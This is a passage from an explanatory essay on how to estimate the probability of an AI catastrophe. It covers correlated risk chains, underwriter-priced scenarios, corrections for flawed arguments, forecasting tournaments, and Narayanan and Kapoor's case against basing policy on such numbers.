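The covariance is positive when x and y tend to be high together. For example, if both steps depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI, both might have a 10% chance or both a 90% chance, with the two cases equally likely. The product is then 1% or 81%, and its mean is 41%. Ignoring the connection and multiplying the two averages of 50% would give 25%, the same kind of error as ignoring the flood.

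Someone who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about others too, but the interactive model leaves out such connections. This may partly explain why the curve fitted to the reviewers' answers implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%, even though the reviewers' median total was 9.15%.

Whether the steps in the chain lead to catastrophe or to safety can matter more than the probability of any one step. In Carlsmith's version, six things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues that many things must go right for people to avoid one. With two steps at 50% each, the chance of catastrophe is 25% on the first view and 75% on the second. Choosing between them requires deciding what happens if nobody does anything special, which is much of what people disagree about.

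### Writing scenarios and pricing them

AI companies mostly measure what their models can do. Touzet and colleagues point out that these measurements are only an input to a risk estimate, since they don't show who would use the ability, against whom, or what would happen next. They describe a 2025 study in which Murray tried to fill part of this gap. Cybersecurity experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. The experts could still be wrong about attackers, but they were judging a specific step using evidence of what the model could do.

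A loss of control is harder to break into steps. An engineer can use a reactor's blueprint to list its parts and ask how each might fail. Developers have no such list for an AI model, because they train it instead of assembling it from parts they understand. Touzet and colleagues also compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. They want the same for AI, but think today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees.

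*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses on scenarios that nobody has thought of. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. An agency would publish the results and start again with a new story. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers.

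Keeping the groups apart should help because people who spend weeks writing a vivid story may come to believe it. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can more easily call it far-fetched.

The proposal builds on an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the government specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Insurers can estimate their losses because they know which buildings and workers they cover, but they don't have to estimate how likely the attack is. For AI catastrophes, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses, and underwriters have no past claims to base it on.

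Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model measures how far an analyst who ignores imagined disasters falls short of the underwriters' estimate. It mostly assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so it can't show that they would get the probability right. If underwriters consistently overestimated AI risks, the analyst could be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues consider this possibility, and their remedy depends on having underwriters who are good at spotting exaggerated stories.

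A very detailed story also has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, so the underwriters would have to price the whole class of similar attacks. They would then need to avoid counting the same attack twice when stories overlap.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

No list of scenarios is certain to be complete, and every calculation might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

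P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the total risk. The case where the argument is sound adds almost nothing, so the report supports a risk estimate of about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported figure.

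Most arguments have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

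Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. One analysis put the risk from an American collider below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere.

As an example of a real flaw, they cite the analysis's use of the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, which did not allow for the survivorship problem that Tegmark and Bostrom later raised. If Thomas and Crisford are right about the anthropic shadow, that objection was the mistake, but in either case at least one published argument about the end of the world was wrong.

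A second argument can reduce the correction. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider similarly used three arguments. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, and that if any were stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

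The formula raises tiny probabilities because, if the argument is flawed, the remaining risk is almost always larger than one in a billion. It can move a larger estimate in either direction. If there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's chain is the wrong way to think about AI, his original 5% becomes 3% when the risk in that case is 1%, and 12.5% when it is 20%. A developer's claim that the chance of losing control of a model is one in a billion would be much harder to defend, because it would require near certainty that the safety argument had no flaw.

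### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask many people for the final probability and let each decide how to reach it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in late 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, gives both groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

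| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that the two groups agreed on many predictions about how AI would develop, so the gap seems to come from what they think powerful AI would lead to. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

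Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts. This works if careful thought leads everyone towards the truth. But now that the medians are public, participants in a future tournament could do well by repeating them. They might then agree only because they had read the earlier results.

A record of accurate forecasts on other questions is limited evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one forecast in 100, and each barely changes the forecaster's score. Telling the two apart reliably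 would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

A test using only rare events would work much faster. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events should expect about ten of them to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. Forecasters could therefore show some skill with small probabilities, though that skill might not carry over from dam failures, for example, to AI. A good record on AI milestones is more relevant to Carlsmith's first step, whether the systems become possible, than to his fifth, whether people lose control for good.

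### Should policymakers use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is the frequency of similar past events, but they find the reference classes proposed for AI far too different from the event being forecast. The second is a reliable theory, like the physics that lets astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, but the tournament's participants mostly supported theirs with speculation anyone might offer.

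Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the numbers to be too high, partly because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, whereas overstating a rare risk brings almost no penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages forecasters to report the higher end of their range. But they concede in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean of that range, which is the number a cost–benefit calculation needs.

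Their objection is partly about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that an expert guess of 3% does not meet that standard. They therefore want policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

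One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader added that policies should also work well if the risk is high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

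Another reply is that governments have to choose anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. Decision makers therefore often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* launch, where engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warning. NASA's managers estimated a much lower risk than the engineers did, without better evidence.

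Even the sceptical forecasts are high by the standards of other industries. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 works out to a roughly 1 in 20,000 chance of human extinction each year, about half the rate that cautious analysts predicted for core damage in a single reactor. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that 0.38% may also be a vast overestimate, and no data can currently prove them wrong. A government can still decide that the risk deserves serious study without choosing between 0.38% and 3%, but it would need a much better estimate to decide how much economic growth to give up to reduce it.

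A single probability also leaves out how much a policy would change the risk. Another reader of the essay used asteroids as an example. If everyone expected astronomers to deflect any dangerous asteroid, forecasters would put the risk near zero, but the risk would rise if the astronomers stopped work. Likewise, two forecasters might both give AI catastrophe a 1% chance, one because AI seems naturally easy to control and the other because governments seem likely to regulate it strictly. They would give opposite answers if a government asked whether it could safely drop its regulations.
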